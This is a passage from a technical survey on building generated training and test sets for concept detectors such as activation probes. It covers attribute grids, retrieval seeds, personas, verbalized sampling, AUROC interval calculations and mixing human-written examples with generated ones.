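|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500, many of them about particular words | One abstract concept |
| Prompted model | GPT-4o mini, which also wrote the positives | Llama and Gemma models, which wrote none of the texts |
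| Prompted model's score | 0, 1 or 2 | Continuous, from the probabilities of two answers |
| Choice of prompt | One rating prompt | Best of four for each model, judged on samples from four of the outside datasets |
| Training examples | 144 per concept | About 8,000 |

The coarse scale could by itself explain the reading vector's lead over the prompted model in AxBench. Suppose 5% of the prompted model's pairs are ties, which count as half correct. If a finer scale put 80% of those pairs in the right order, the AUROC would rise by 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.015, slightly more than the reading vector's lead. But GPT-4o mini may be unusually good at recognising a concept that it inserted itself, which would raise its score.

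Trained detectors also have an advantage on human-written tests that resemble their training data. McKenzie and colleagues contrast their result with work by Tillman and Mossing, in which some probes beat prompting. They suggest that the results differ because Tillman and Mossing trained on real data that was closer to the test, and because McKenzie's team put more effort into its prompts. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) also reports that probes beat larger prompted models on a test of harmful requests, but cautions that nobody had tuned those models to that type of data or done much to improve the prompt. Any similarity between training and test text may therefore give trained detectors an advantage, whether or not the same model generated both.

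Prompted models can also lose accuracy when moving from generated to human text. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports that language models are substantially worse at grading real students' mathematical reasoning than synthetic solutions. If prompted models lose as much accuracy as probes, the ranking stays the same.

A narrow test can also reverse the ranking of two trained detectors. The prompt-injection study compared Attention Tracker with a new method, AttnDA. AttnDA was 0.02 worse on the set of single messages but 0.05 better on AgentDojo and 0.11 better on another set of agent tasks. Someone testing only on single messages would have chosen Attention Tracker, which does worse on agent tasks. Both methods used the same GPT-4 training examples, so the generator cannot explain the change in ranking.

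Replacing one class with generated text can completely disrupt a ranking. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) tests five methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 with human-written negatives from Wikipedia and scientific papers, but from 0.02 to 0.93 with negatives written by the language model GPT-Neo. Most of the methods misclassified machine-written text as training data. This is an extreme case, but AxBench's positives and ordinary negatives also come from different models.

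Generated tests sometimes preserve the ranking of models. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compares models' accuracy on generated and human-written questions, and finds a correlation of 0.74 in one case. In another, GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored near 100%, and the correlation was 0.28. Similarly, if two detectors both score above 0.99 on a generated set, the difference between their scores is weak evidence of which is better.

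### A comparison that would settle the question

The most direct test would run the same detectors on generated and human-written examples of the same concept. The high-stakes study already supplies three of the four scores:

| | Generated test set | Six outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama-3.3-70B | above 0.99 | 0.916 |
| Prompted Llama-3.3-70B | – | 0.929 or 0.970 |

McKenzie and colleagues do not report the prompted model's score on the generated test set. If the model scored 0.95, the probe would lead by at least 0.04 there but trail on the outside text, so the choice of test set would reverse the ranking. If the model scored above 0.99, as the probe did, the generated set would be too easy to rank the two. The team released its data and code, so somebody could measure the missing score without generating new examples.

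A fuller version would add a test set written by a second generator from the same prompts. If the probe's lead shrank on that set, the shared generator would be responsible. If the lead remained and disappeared only on human text, the more likely cause would be that both generated sets lack something, such as subtle cases or whole kinds of example. The prompted model should be neither the generator nor the labeller, should give continuous scores, and should use a prompt chosen on separate data. People should label at least a sample of both sets. The comparison should also cover several concepts, since the ranking for high-stakes situations may not hold for sarcasm or deception.

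## Widening generation with seeds, attribute lists and personas

To make a generator cover more cases, researchers usually change the prompt for each call by adding a different topic, source passage or imagined writer. They have also asked for several examples in one call and shown the generator what it has already written.

### Lists of attributes

An attribute list names ways texts can differ, such as subtopic, length and style, and gives several possible values for each. Each prompt combines values picked at random. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, tested this method on four collections of real text, each divided into 23 to 50 topics. ChatGPT suggested attributes and values, and the researchers chose the best ones. A prompt for a newspaper article about the federal budget might specify 30 to 80 words of investigative journalism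 on defence spending in North America. Each topic had between 400 and 1,000 combinations.

The team trained BERT classifiers on real texts, on texts from a plain prompt that named only the topic, and on texts from prompts with attributes. They tested all of them on real text. The table also gives the average embedding similarity between texts on the same topic, where lower means more varied:

| Collection | Similarity: real | Plain prompt | Attributes | Accuracy: real | Plain prompt | Attributes |
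|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 84% | 75% | 81% |
| Amazon reviews | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 82% | 57% | 66% |
| Reddit | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 84% | 53% | 63% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 68% | 43% | 49% |

Attributes raised accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, and 5% of the querying budget was enough to match the plain prompt's full set. On Stack Exchange, attributes closed 71% of the gap in similarity between plain-prompt and real texts but only 25% of the gap in accuracy, so something other than a lack of variety must account for most of the remaining accuracy gap.

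The combinations matter as well as the values. When the researchers used the best-performing value of each attribute in every prompt, the classifier did significantly worse than with random combinations.

Attribute lists mainly help with missing kinds of examples, and only if someone lists those kinds. They can also make the labels less accurate. For the topic "economy", ChatGPT generated the value "effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers", which fits "international business" equally well. Removing such values raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. The same problem can occur with a single concept. A prompt for a low-stakes message set in an emergency ward will often produce a high-stakes one.

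### A grid of 72 cells

Random combinations work well for thousands of examples but leave holes in a small set. If a researcher draws 72 times at random from 72 combinations, about 26 of them will never come up, because (71/72)^72 is 0.37. For a test set it is safer to list every combination and fill each one. Here is such a grid for the concept of high stakes:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Situation | Medicines at home; personal debt; machinery at work; a court deadline; looking after a baby; travel in bad weather |
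| Text form | Message to a chatbot; social media post; professional's note; log of an AI agent's tool calls |
| Explicitness | Stated (the text names what could go wrong); implied (the facts show the danger but the text never names it); passing (one detail in a text about something else) |

Six situations, four forms and three degrees of explicitness make 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 cells.

Some cells make no sense. A bare log of tool calls has no commentary in which a danger could be stated, which removes six cells. An agent's log is also unlikely to be about looking after a baby, which removes the two remaining cells for that pairing and leaves 64. The researcher should drop these cells for negatives too. If the set had low-stakes logs about babies but no high-stakes ones, a detector could classify those logs correctly without detecting stakes.

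Next, the generator writes five positives for each cell. For a social media post that mentions a danger to a baby in passing, it might write: "Lazy Sunday. Pancakes, then a two-hour nap on the sofa with the baby on my chest, then the match." Falling asleep on a sofa with a baby carries a risk of suffocation, but the post is about a pleasant day. Changing "baby" to "cat" gives a matching negative. Editing every positive this way keeps each situation and form equally common in both classes.

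The generator may not produce the requested degree of explicitness. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write exam questions at ten levels of difficulty. For questions on language understanding, the correlation between requested and actual difficulty was only 0.021. Explicitness may be easier to control, but each text's label and cell should still be decided by raters who have not seen the prompt.

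With invented but plausible figures, the positives might survive as follows:

| Explicitness | Cells | Written | Left after removing near-copies | Label confirmed | Cells with at least 3 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 18 | 90 | 78 | 76 | 18 |
| Implied | 23 | 115 | 104 | 83 | 20 |
| Passing | 23 | 115 | 110 | 46 | 8 |
| Total | 64 | 320 | 292 | 205 | 46 |

This example assumes that every text has the degree of explicitness requested for it. Filtering shifted the mix of texts away from the one the grid produced. Passing mentions fell from 36% of the texts to 22%, while stated dangers rose from 28% to 37%. Reporting only "64 cells, 205 positives" would hide this shift, so researchers should report the count for each cell after filtering. Since 40% of the passing mentions passed the filter, getting five of them per cell would take about 13 attempts in each.

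Some of the rejected texts may have been correct. A rater who doesn't know about the danger of sofas would call the Sunday post low-stakes. Subtle positives often depend on such knowledge, so it makes sense to ask a specialist before deleting texts from these cells.

Filling every cell of the grid equally also produces a mixture that no real source has. In Yu and colleagues' hand-checked samples, real New York Times articles were mostly about North America, whereas articles generated with attributes were spread fairly evenly over the continents. An even spread is useful for finding weaknesses, but to estimate performance in use, the researcher has to weight the score for each part of the grid by how common such cases are in real text.

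A further objection is that a grid can contain only what its designer thought of. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026) raise this objection to handmade lists of personas and scenarios in general, and their results suggest that better scenarios are not enough. They had GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 2.5 Flash write tutoring and emotional-support conversations, using scenarios taken from real ones. They then used a classifier to distinguish the generated conversations from real ones by features such as message length and how often a tutor gave hints. On a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 100, the generated conversations scored 94 to 99, while real conversations compared with other real ones scored 2 to 5.

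Many of the differences were in how the conversations unfolded. When a separate model, trained on real conversations, first planned the sequence of moves, the score without surface features such as length fell from 83–96 to 51–65. A grid of situations and forms would not have varied that sequence. Anyone testing detectors on long conversations may need an attribute for it, such as whether the danger comes up at the start or after twenty harmless turns.

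### Real passages as seeds

Retrieval can supply details that nobody would think to list. *SYNTHESIZRR* (Divekar and Durrett, 2024) starts with 50 to 100 human-written examples per class and uses each one as a search query on a large document collection. It keeps up to 50 results per query, leaving out those nearly identical to the query or barely related to it. A language model then rewrites each document as an example with the required label. For instance, it turns a neutral news article into a slanted one to create training data for detecting political bias.

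The rewritten texts contained far more specifics. The 8,000 product reviews generated by ordinary prompting with 32 examples mentioned 480 different organisations, compared with 2,718 for the retrieval method and 3,943 for real reviews. One review from ordinary prompting, for example, praises "this company" and an "external drive" but gives no other details. On most tasks, the retrieval method's wording was also nearly as varied as that of human text.

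The gains in accuracy depended on what the comparison method had to work with. These are averages over six classification tasks, with Llama 2 as the generator:

| Training data | Accuracy on real text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting, no examples in the prompt | 65.3% |
| Retrieved passages, no examples in the prompt | 77.3% |
| Ordinary prompting, 32 examples in the prompt | 80.1% |
| Retrieved passages, 3 examples in the prompt | 81.4% |
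| The human-written seed examples alone | 80.3% |
| The full human-written training set | 89.4% |

The 12-point gain without examples in the prompt came from an uneven comparison, because the retrieval method had already used the human examples as search queries, while ordinary prompting had none. Once both methods had examples in the prompt, the gain was 1.3 points. Even the best generated data beat the seed examples alone by only 1.1 points on average. Generated data was 5 points better than the seeds for detecting humour but 4 points worse for detecting political bias, perhaps because a model asked to slant an article does so in its own way.

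Divekar and Durrett also compared their retrieval method with attribute lists on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. A classifier trained on 6,000 texts was 80% accurate with attribute lists and 84 to 86% accurate with retrieval. The two methods used different models to generate the texts, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference.

For concept detection, retrieval mainly reduces repetition, but it can also add kinds of examples that nobody anticipated if the document collection contains them. A passage retrieved because it resembles a real example gives the concept a natural setting, whereas AxBench's seed instructions are unrelated to the concept. Retrieval needs a collection close to the task, and there may not be one for private chatbot conversations.

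The method's labelling also carries a risk, because each retrieved document takes the label of the example used to retrieve it. If the high-stakes examples are mostly medical, the documents labelled high-stakes will be too, and the detector can learn to recognise medicine instead of high stakes. Rewriting every passage twice, once with the concept and once without, removes topic as a clue.

### Several examples in one call

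A model asked for one joke per call can keep returning its most likely joke, but it will rarely repeat itself when asked for five in a single reply. Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose as a remedy for the narrowing they attribute to typicality bias, asks for five responses and a probability for each. The prompt can request responses from the whole range of possible answers or only those with a probability below a limit such as 0.10. Lowering the limit makes the responses more varied.

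Across poems, stories and jokes, embedding-based diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with single requests. Diversity increased 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones. The standard version of the method lowered writing quality somewhat, especially in smaller models.

It is less clear how much the probabilities contribute beyond asking for a list. Human raters scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

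| Task | One per call | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes, while adding the probabilities produced most of the gain for poems and stories.

Zhang and colleagues also generated 1,000 maths questions with each method and fine-tuned small models on them. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8% before fine-tuning. Training on the narrower set of questions, written one per call, lowered it to 30.6%. Accuracy rose to 34.3% with questions written in lists, 36.1% with standard verbalized sampling, and 37.5% with verbalized sampling that used repeated requests for more questions in the same conversation.

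*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a less favourable result on simple questions with many correct answers. When researchers asked GPT-4o for all the answers in one list, its first 50 answers covered 90% of the correct ones. Asking for probabilities as well lowered coverage to 84%, and the original verbalized sampling prompt reached 69%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding probabilities made almost no difference. A plain list may be enough when the possible answers are short and well known, as attribute values usually are.

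The stated probabilities are also not reliable measurements of how common a case is. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged over ten trials, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for American states were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. For open-ended ideas, such numbers were much less informative. Lingo and Chhajer had GPT-5-mini estimate how likely another model would be to produce each of its ideas, and these estimates had a correlation of only −0.065 with the ideas' distance from the centre of the set.

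Asking for several examples in one call mainly reduces repetition, though it may also bring in missing kinds of examples if the model already produces them occasionally. Asking only for unlikely examples is riskier in a test set, because the results may be odd in ways that real text is not, and common cases will be scarce. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes another prompting method, which adds random strings to the process as a source of randomness. This might also reduce repetition, but a random string cannot direct the generator towards a kind of case that the researcher knows is missing.

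### A memory of earlier calls

Even lists repeat themselves from one call to the next. Dynamic Context Evolution, the method that Lingo and Chhajer designed to prevent this, stores an embedding of every accepted idea and applies three measures:

- **Memory:** it rejects a new idea if its embedding similarity to any stored idea is above 0.85.
- **Changing prompts:** each prompt lists the ten latest ideas, five from the most crowded part of the set, and the number in each category. It also adds one of four instructions in turn, such as to reverse an assumption that recent ideas share.
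- **Obviousness filter:** it rejects an idea if the generator estimates at least a 10% chance that another model would produce it.

The full method reduced the rate of near-copies to zero in all three subjects tested, including exam questions, where near-copies had made up a third of the late output. Memory alone did the same in the one subject where the researchers tested it. The changing prompts seemed to add breadth, since the full method produced 17 or 18 clusters of packaging ideas per run, compared with 9 for memory alone. That evidence is weak, because the result for memory alone comes from a single run and the counts depend heavily on the clustering settings. When the researchers lowered the minimum cluster size from five ideas to three, plain prompting produced more clusters than the full method.

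The obviousness filter is likely to make a test set worse. Of 1,000 packaging ideas from plain prompting, it would have rejected 852, including 826 that were not near-copies of earlier ideas. Rejecting obvious ideas may help someone looking for inventions, but a high-stakes monitor will mostly process ordinary cases, such as a missed dose or an unpaid bill, and a test without them would provide little evidence of how it performs.

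Strict filtering can also leave too little data. After filtering, only 54 exam questions remained for training a classifier to sort them into five categories, compared with 355 from plain prompting. The classifier's F1 was 13%, against 84% with the unfiltered questions. Raising the similarity limit to 0.90 left 164 questions and an F1 of 45%. These figures exaggerate how much filtering hurts performance, because each classifier's test questions came from the same generated set as its training questions, and in the unfiltered set many were probably near-copies of training ones. Filtering still leaves less data, though, and the similarity limit needs adjusting for each subject.

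The method's categories also worked badly. The generator wrote its own category labels and produced 707 different ones for 950 ideas, so almost every category looked underfilled. Using the cells of a fixed grid as the categories would avoid this. The program could then show the generator the texts already in a cell and ask for others. This would cost little, since the full method cost about 50 US cents per 1,000 ideas.

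Memory helps only with repetition. It can reject a fortieth complaint about meetings, but it doesn't add deadpan remarks if the generator never writes them.

### Personas

A persona is a short description of an imagined person, such as "a moving company driver", which the prompt tells the generator to write as or write for. The attraction is that personas are easy to produce in enormous numbers, while attribute lists take work. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, built a collection called Persona Hub in three steps:

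1. They gave a language model texts from the web and asked who was likely to read, write or like each one. A guideline on giving injections to children led to a paediatric nurse.
2. They asked who was close to each persona, and repeated this up to six steps out. This added people who leave few traces on the web, such as the nurse's young patient.
3. They removed personas whose wording or embedding was more than 0.9 similar to another's.

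About 1.016 billion personas remained. The paper's examples show why the idea became popular. When asked for a maths problem, the generator given a driver persona wrote about fuel for a delivery round, while a chemist persona led to a problem about the rate of a reaction and a musician persona to one about the period of an audio signal.

#### Measured diversity

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested whether personas produce diverse text. They first compared two collections of instructions generated with Persona Hub personas with two written by people. The persona-based collections were less diverse on all five measures. For example, their n-gram diversity was 2.00 and 1.51, compared with 2.33 and 2.44 for the human collections. Differences in length could explain part of the gap.

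They then had models answer 100 creative-writing requests with no persona, with a detailed persona, or with only the first clause of the same persona. "A PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". Some prompts also limited the answer to about the length of a human one. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters. Lower is more diverse in every column except n-gram diversity:

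| Answers | Compression ratio | Compression ratio, parts of speech | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.36 | 5.50 | 3.15 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Short persona | 2.30 | 5.01 | 3.23 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Detailed persona | 2.27 | 4.90 | 3.26 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| No persona, length limit | 2.29 | 4.95 | 3.32 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Detailed persona, length limit | 2.20 | 4.71 | 3.38 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
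| Written by people | 2.51 | 4.91 | 3.03 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Personas improved four of the five measures and left the similarity score, the only measure based on embeddings, unchanged. Detailed persona descriptions did hardly any better than short ones. A length limit alone helped about as much as a detailed persona, and more on three measures.

Detailed personas had mixed effects on Llama-3.3-70B, the smaller of the two main models. Both compression ratios improved, but self-repetition rose from 1.89 to 2.50 and the other two measures became very slightly worse. Personas also made DeepSeek's answers more uniform in length, whereas a group of different writers should produce more varied lengths.

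#### Why the voice changes more than the subject

A persona affects whatever the rest of the prompt leaves open. "Create a maths problem" leaves the subject open, so a driver persona produces a problem about driving. A prompt for a test example usually specifies the concept, the label, and perhaps the situation and form. If it specifies a chatbot message about a missed dose of insulin, the driver and chemist personas both produce messages about that, and only the wording can vary.

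Kambhatla and colleagues found that answers generated with short personas and with detailed ones were more alike when the request was longer, with a correlation of 0.36. They conclude that detailed instructions override the persona. Their main measures concern wording, so the study provides little evidence about how far personas widen the range of subjects when the request is vague.

When a persona does change the subject of an example, the new subject tends to be the persona's job or hobby. Real nurses also write about parking fines and their children's homework, so a set built from thousands of personas could cover thousands of occupations and still miss most of what people in those occupations write about.

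#### Caricature

Earlier studies that Kambhatla and colleagues cite found that persona prompting can stereotype the groups it represents and understate the variety within them. A generator prompted to write as a teenager may use slang in every line, although a real fifteen-year-old might ask about insulin much as an adult would.

Such exaggeration gives a detector misleading clues. If the sarcastic posts come from teenagers and grumpy pensioners, and the sincere ones from nurses and teachers, the detector can succeed by recognising the character instead of the sarcasm. Using every persona for both classes prevents this, but it does not make the texts realistic. A detector that works on caricatures of old people may not work on messages from real ones.

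*DeepPersona* (2025) attributes the problem to shallow personas and generates much fuller profiles. When these profiles were used to simulate citizens of various countries, the results on a personality test were 17% closer to real ones than those from ordinary simulation. This is evidence that the profiles better match a population's average answers, which is a different goal from producing varied text. For a test set, Kambhatla and colleagues' results favour short personas, and a requested text length that varies from prompt to prompt is probably worth adding first.

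Personas mostly reduce repeated wording. They can also add new kinds of cases when the prompt leaves the subject open, but they don't by themselves produce subtle or borderline examples of a concept.

### Choosing attributes for a probe

Most of these results come from fine-tuned text classifiers or from measures of the text, not from activation probes. Fine-tuning changes a model's internal features to suit the training data, whereas a probe can only use features the model already has. A probe might therefore need less variety to find the right features, or benefit less from added variety.

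Checkervarty's experiments provide more direct evidence, because prompts that named the kinds of example, in effect an attribute list with one attribute, produced better probes for two of the three concepts. McKenzie and colleagues also used attribute lists, but they did not report how a probe trained on their original, simpler prompts would have done on outside text.

Checkervarty's transfer test can also help researchers decide which attributes are worth varying. They could train a probe on the "stated" cells of the 72-cell grid and test it on the "passing" ones, then do the same for pairs of situations and pairs of text forms, and generate more training examples wherever the AUROC is low. Tone, length and form made little difference to McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high stakes, so it may be better to focus on varying situations and explicitness in the training examples.

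The test set should keep all four text forms even so, because good transfer between generated forms may not carry over to real ones.

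## Adding human-written examples

Human-written examples can be used to test a detector, train it, and guide what the generator writes. When they are scarce, they should go to testing first, because generated examples can replace much of the training data but cannot show how well a detector works on human-written text.

A researcher with 50 labelled human texts should probably put all of them in the test set. With 300, it might make sense to keep 200 for testing and use the other 100 for training or for guiding generation. The test texts must not be used for either purpose. If a researcher reads them while writing prompts, the generated examples will resemble the test set and the score will be too high.

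### How many test examples are enough

An AUROC measured on a small sample can differ a lot from the detector's true AUROC. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates how much it varies by chance:

variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A), Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Here A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of positives and n₀ is the number of negatives. Q₁ approximates the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives, as *The Fermi–Dirac distribution provides a calibrated probabilistic output for binary classifiers* explains. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the 95% interval is A ± 1.96 standard errors.

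Take an AUROC of 0.85 with 100 positives and 100 negatives. Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781 and A² is 0.7225, so the variance is (0.1275 + 99 × 0.0166 + 99 × 0.0586) / 10,000 = 0.00076. The standard error is 0.028, and the interval runs from 0.80 to 0.90. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Examples in each class | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.056 | 0.74–0.96 |
| 50 | 0.039 | 0.77–0.93 |
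| 100 | 0.028 | 0.80–0.90 |
| 200 | 0.019 | 0.81–0.89 |
| 400 | 0.014 | 0.82–0.88 |

A hundred human-written examples of each class are enough to show that a detector that scores 0.99 on generated text does much worse on human text, but not enough to establish small differences. If a detector scores 0.95 on generated text and 0.90 on human text, with 100 examples of each class in both sets, the difference of 0.05 has a margin of error of 0.054. With 200 of each class, the margin is 0.038, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

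The simple interval can extend past 1, the highest possible score, when the score is close to 1. The test set of doctor–patient conversations that McKenzie and Checkervarty both used has only 43 examples in each class, so the simple interval for a score of 0.96 would end slightly above 1. *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* describes the usual solution, which is to calculate the interval for log(A / (1 − A)), where A is the score, and then convert the ends back. The standard error of log(A / (1 − A)) is the standard error of A divided by A(1 − A). For the score of 0.96, this method gives an interval of 0.89 to 0.99.

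Adding negatives can't make up for a lack of positives, because it can't reduce the variance below (Q₂ − A²) / n₁. With 30 positives and an AUROC of 0.85, the standard error is at least 0.044. Medical researchers have the same problem with rare conditions. In *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, an expected 41 positives and 152 negatives gave a standard error of 0.047 for an AUROC of 0.75. An even split of the same 193 patients would have given 0.035.

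The formula assumes the examples are independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the formula may understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from one patient. Several messages from one user would cause the same problem. In that case it is safer to resample whole users at random many times and see how much the AUROC varies.

Researchers comparing two detectors should test both on the same texts. According to *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, the variance of the difference is then

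V(A₁ − A₂) = V(A₁) + V(A₂) − 2C(A₁, A₂)

where C is the covariance, which is positive if both detectors tend to find the same texts hard. For two detectors near 0.85 with 100 texts in each class, the standard error of the difference is 0.039 on separate test sets. On a shared set it falls to 0.025 if the two scores have a correlation of 0.6.

### Separate scores for human and generated text

Combining 100 human-written texts and 900 generated ones into one test narrows the confidence interval but makes the score hard to interpret. The combined test also compares human-written positives with generated negatives, and generated positives with human-written negatives, so its score depends partly on how the detector responds to the two styles of writing.

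Suppose a detector gives generated text higher scores in general, whether or not the concept is present. Its AUROCs for the four kinds of pair might be:

| | Human negatives | Generated negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Human positives | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Generated positives | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The same detector gets a different combined AUROC depending on how much of each class is generated. If half of each class is generated, the combined AUROC is the average of the four AUROCs, 0.83, which is lower than the score on either source alone. If 90% of each class is generated, it is 0.94. If all the positives are generated and all the negatives are human-written, it is 1.00.

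Researchers should therefore report the human score and the generated score separately, each with its interval and the number of positives and negatives. The first row of the table is also worth reporting, because a large difference between its two numbers means that the detector responds to the source of the text. If the human texts come from several sources, researchers should also report a score for each source.

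### Human examples in the training set

McKenzie and colleagues tested how much a few examples from the place where a probe will be used can improve it. Four of their six outside datasets had a development split, which shares no examples with the test split. The team trained probes in three ways:

- on development examples alone
- on the roughly 8,000 generated examples first, then for 20 more passes over the development examples
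- on both together, with each development example included five times so that the generated ones didn't swamp it

Half of the development examples were high-stakes, and the team trained and tested each probe five times. Adding only 32 development examples to the generated data improved the average AUROC. With more of them, the probe outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which had previously done better. Even with 256 development examples, the probe trained on both kinds of data did better than the one trained on development examples alone, though its lead shrank as the number of development examples grew.

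Training on generated examples first and development examples second worked slightly better than training on both together. This may be because even 256 development examples repeated five times make up only 14% of the combined set.

The comparison with the prompted model is uneven, because the probe learned from labelled examples from the same source as the test, while the prompted model used such examples only to choose among four prompts. The team also did not try training the fine-tuned language models on development examples, which might have improved them as much as it improved the probes.

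Checkervarty reports how quickly probes trained on examples from existing datasets overtake probes trained on generated examples, measured by mean AUROC. The generated examples come from prompts that named the kinds, and the scores for probes trained on them are averaged over four generators.

| Concept | Training data | 10 examples | 30 | 80 | 170 | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Existing | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 (590) |
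| High-stakes | Generated | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 (590) |
| Harmful reply | Existing | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 (170) |
| Harmful reply | Generated | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 (590) |
| Instruction-following | Existing | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.97 (300) |
| Instruction-following | Generated | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.84 (590) |

With 30 examples or fewer, generated text did about as well as existing text or better. With 170 examples, existing text did better for all three concepts, by 0.18 for instruction-following. This supports putting the first human examples in the test set, since a few of them would add little to training beyond what generated text could. McKenzie's result is a partial exception, because adding 32 human examples to generated data did help.

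#### Evidence from text classifiers

Human data also mostly worked better in earlier research on text classifiers. In *The Parrot Dilemma*, Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues (2023) compared human and model-generated training data on ten social science tasks, including detecting politeness, condescension and emotion. They started with up to 500 human-labelled texts per task and enlarged each set up to tenfold, adding either more human-labelled texts or imitations of the original texts written by GPT-4 or Llama 2. Classifiers trained on only human data generally did as well as those trained with the imitations, or better.

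The main exceptions were emotions (13 classes) and social dimensions of conversation (nine classes), both of which included rare classes. The generated sets had equal numbers of examples for every class, while the human sets kept their natural imbalance, so the advantage may come from the balancing as much as from the generated text. Still, researchers studying a rare concept need extra positive examples.

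GPT-4 and Llama 2 are out of date, but later results are similar. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* found the gap on larger training sets described earlier, and also found that training on human data gave up to 4 points higher F1 than generated data on English sarcasm, where adding more examples of either type barely helped. Training on human data also failed less often, so averaging only the successful runs would understate its advantage.

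*Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports more mixed results for classifying software requirements. Compared with human data, generated data gave an F1 score 15 points higher for identifying defects but 10 points lower for identifying functional requirements. The comparison used the best of several generated sets for each task, which favours generated data.

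Adding generated text to human text can also lower performance. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025), researchers replaced a growing share of a human training set with generated text, and performance gradually fell for all three models on both tasks, even where the generated text made the set more diverse. Performance also declined when they added more and more generated text to a small, fixed human set. This conflicts with the high-stakes result, where generated data still helped alongside 256 human examples. The order of training may explain the difference, since McKenzie's best probes were trained on human text last. The 2025 study also fine-tuned whole models, which can pick up more of a generator's patterns than a small probe can.

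#### Rules for mixing

The human-written and generated examples should contain the same proportion of positives. Real positives are much rarer than real negatives, but combining generated positives with human negatives could let a detector succeed by recognising the generator's style, as in AxBench. If there are 20 human positives and thousands of human negatives, a researcher can balance the sources by using 20 of the negatives, or by giving the human positives more weight.

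It also helps to train a second detector without the human examples and test both on the same human texts. The difference in their performance shows whether more human training data is worth collecting.

### Using human text to guide generation

People can also improve a generated set without writing any of it. In *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023) studied two ways to do this, correcting wrong labels and removing texts outside the intended subject. They had GPT-3 write about 5,600 texts for most of eight classification tasks. To increase variety, they raised the temperature and lowered the probability of words that had already appeared often. Both methods made the texts more diverse but also made more labels wrong.

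Correcting every label raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on the most varied sets by 14.4 percentage points. It also increased the benefit of variety. The gain from using the two methods together, compared with using neither, rose from 9.4 points without corrections to 17.8 points with them.

Nobody has to read every text to get some of this benefit. Chung and colleagues corrected a sample, trained a small classifier on it for each label, and used these classifiers to revise the rest. For each possible label, the final score was

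score = 0.3 × (1 if the prompt requested this label, otherwise 0) + 0.7 × (the classifier's confidence in this label)

Suppose a prompt requested a high-stakes message, but the classifiers give "high-stakes" 0.2 and "low-stakes" 0.8. With a weight of 0.3 on the requested label and 0.7 on the classifiers' scores, high-stakes gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 and low-stakes gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the label changes to low-stakes. After 180 corrections, classifiers trained on the most varied sets outperformed GPT-3 classifying the texts itself from a few examples.

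These "human" corrections were simulated using correct labels from a model trained on real labelled data or, for one task, from GPT-3, so the results show what corrections of that quality could achieve. A current generator would make fewer obvious mistakes than GPT-3, leaving less to correct. Corrections are probably still worthwhile for subtle and borderline examples, where the requested label is least reliable.

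Removing out-of-scope texts had no consistent effect on accuracy. One of the researchers read 360 texts per task and found that 21% were out of scope in the emotion task but under 4% in every other task, so there was usually little to remove. The researchers suggest that the filter may also have deleted useful texts near the boundary between two labels.

#### Ranking generated sets with unlabelled text

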